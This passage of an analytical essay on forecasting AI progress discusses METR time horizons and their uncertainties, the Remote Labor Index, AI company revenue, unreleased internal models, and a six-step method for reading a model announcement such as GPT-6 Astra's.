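where h is the time horizon. A model with a horizon of 40 hours would succeed at 50% of 40-hour tasks, 80% of 10-hour tasks and 90% of tasks that take about four and a half hours. A headline figure of "a working week" therefore doesn't mean that one could hand the model a week's work and expect to get it back finished.

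Progress on this measure has been very fast. In January 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. That month Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Less than two months later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

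The individual figures have become much less certain as the tasks have grown longer. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that the model couldn't do, so it could not easily distinguish a very good model from an excellent one. Long tasks are also expensive to time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the rest would take.

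The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined a different source of error, METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. If those estimates were wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole curve without changing its slope. Forecasters can therefore trust the growth rate more than the claim that a model has reached 12 or 40 hours. One possible bias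 remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had reached an hour by early 2025, so part of the growth in between was probably easier to achieve. This doesn't explain the rapid growth since early 2025.

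*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calls METR's work the best benchmark available but notes that its tasks are mostly coding, where AI companies put a disproportionate share of their effort. The time horizon for an average office task might be much shorter and might grow more slowly.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, partly addresses this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and others that need judgment. In one judgment task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both resemble parts of a researcher's job that companies can't easily train models for, because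 no program can check whether an idea for an experiment is worth pursuing.

Work that can't be graded automatically is slow to measure. An expert has to read every answer, experts disagree, and a model may have to run for days to produce one attempt. As AI gets better at tasks with automatic graders, forecasts depend more on these slow measurements.

### Requests from real colleagues

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish the length of tasks their models can complete in the companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these figures with time horizons calculated from the same models' ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the calculated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's published figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the calculated horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12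 minutes. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

The gap is large, but some of it may have little to do with how long a model can work. Colleagues make requests that are unclear, or that nobody could fulfil. In the simple curve above, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours. Suppose the model's ability stays the same, but 15% of requests are impossible whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the model must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones, and its 80% horizon shrinks to 2.5 hours. If 19% are impossible, it shrinks to 30 minutes, and at 20% the model no longer has an 80% horizon.

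Naam's comparison also uses horizons converted from index scores, not horizons that METR measured for each model. It would be more convincing at 50% success, where a few impossible requests matter less. Still, Naam's broader point fits METR's new results, because real work is rarely as well specified as a benchmark. Forecasters should expect AI to do whole jobs later than the time horizon alone would suggest.

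### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work because it tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

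On an S-shaped curve like the ECI's, the rise from 2.5% to 21% is a larger improvement than the rise from 21% to 41.3%, although they are roughly 19 and 20 percentage points. The odds of success went from 1:39 to about 1:4, and then to about 7:10, which makes the earlier improvement 2.4 times as large in the units of the ECI formula. The models of 2025 may also have been closer to useful than 2.5% suggests, because a project counts only if the whole result is good enough. Agents that did most of a project well but spoiled one part would have scored zero on it.

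Human judges make this benchmark harder to train for than one with an automatic grader. But AI companies hope to sell freelance work, and they can buy practice projects and rubrics that resemble the benchmark's. Freelance projects are also unusually self-contained, because the client writes down what they want, supplies the files and receives a finished product. Most employees have to spend part of the day finding out what is wanted, and remember it next month. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote jobs. The benchmark is still more relevant than any of the coding tests to a definition of general intelligence based on economic value, and the rise from 2.5% within 13 months is hard to explain by tuning alone.

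### Does revenue reveal ability?

Revenue is the one measure that depends on customers spending their own money. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel used low revenue as evidence that models lacked important abilities. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies were taking in a tiny fraction of that. Patel disagreed with the common explanation that adoption was slow, because he thought companies would take on a truly human-like AI worker faster than they hire people. It could read a firm's documents in minutes, and an employer could copy a good one instead of taking a risk on a new hire.

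Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposing view, that organisations need years to rebuild their work around a new tool, however good it is. The usual comparison would be electric motors or computers. Patel's reply works only for an AI that can take over a whole job. Existing AI does part of a job well, say 60%, and somebody then has to reorganise the remaining 40%.

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $17.5 billion in 2025, and by August 2026 their combined annualised revenue was around $105 billion. Offices and laws can't have changed enough in eight months to explain that growth, but the models improved greatly, especially as coding agents. This suggests that missing ability had been holding back sales, as Patel said. The growth also shows that adoption can be quick where the product fits existing work, as it does in programming. Other professions may take longer to adopt a model of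 the same quality.

Even $105 billion is only about half a percent of $20 trillion, a cautious reading of "tens of trillions". But that percentage doesn't measure how much of the world's knowledge work AI can do. A programming job that costs a customer $5.56 may save an hour of work worth $100, and competition between AI companies pushes the price towards the cost of running the model rather than the value of the work. Revenue also stays the same if the price of a given ability halves and customers use twice as much of it.

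Revenue also counts only what a company sells, so it leaves out the value of an agent that speeds up OpenAI's own research. It can rise as much because an assistant is pleasant as because it is clever. The timing of growth can help separate the causes. If existing customers give a model much more work within weeks of an upgrade, at unchanged prices, the upgrade probably caused the increase. Growth that comes mainly from new customers buying last year's model is evidence of wider adoption.

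### Models that the public can't use

All customer evidence and most independent tests concern released models. Anthropic's December 2026 charts include three models it had not released, from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心. OpenAI's loss data also end with an unreleased model from November.

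A company may hold back a new model because it is too expensive to serve to millions of people, or because it needs months of post-training and safety tests. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after disappointing alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Someone who followed only the products would have seen no progress in October and then a jump, though the work inside the company may have been quite steady.

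It is uncertain how far public models lag behind internal ones, because an internal model may be unfinished or may never have been meant as a product. If task lengths double every 3.6 months inside companies, as they do outside, a three-month lead would mean that internal models can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. A constant lead doesn't affect estimates of the pace of progress, but a growing lead makes progress look slower than it is. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration did rise when it included unreleased models. Safety worries could widen the gap further, since they tend to delay the strongest models most.

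### Reading a model announcement

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a good model to practise on because OpenAI and outsiders have published a lot about it. A forecaster could go through the evidence in six steps.

1. **Find out which system earned the score.** Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning. Either score is legitimate, but only if the older model it is compared with had the same help.
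2. **Look for the change, not just the level.** Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 gives no information about the pace of progress without an earlier model's score on the same version. Its 21% on the Remote Labor Index does, because the best agent had managed 2.5% eleven months before.
3. **Ask how close each test is to the company's products.** Terminal-Bench, where Astra scored 57.9%, tests what coding agents do all day, and Surge AI's experiment showed that a little practice can raise such scores considerably. The ARC games are further from anything OpenAI sells, though it may have trained on similar ones.
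4. **Check the measures that practice affects least.** OpenAI's loss fell quickly during 2026, so better pretraining probably contributed to Astra as well as more reinforcement learning. On METR's tasks that need judgment, no model did well.
5. **Find out what the company already has behind it.** Within three months OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and trained another model with a still lower loss. September's announcement was out of date as a description of the frontier before most customers had got used to the product.
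6. **Decide which forecast to change.** Astra should considerably shorten a forecast for AI that can do well-specified computer work lasting several days. It should also move a forecast based on Chollet's definition, since Astra needed little experience to master unfamiliar games. A forecast for the automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs should move less, because Astra's work would have satisfied the client on only about one freelance project in five.
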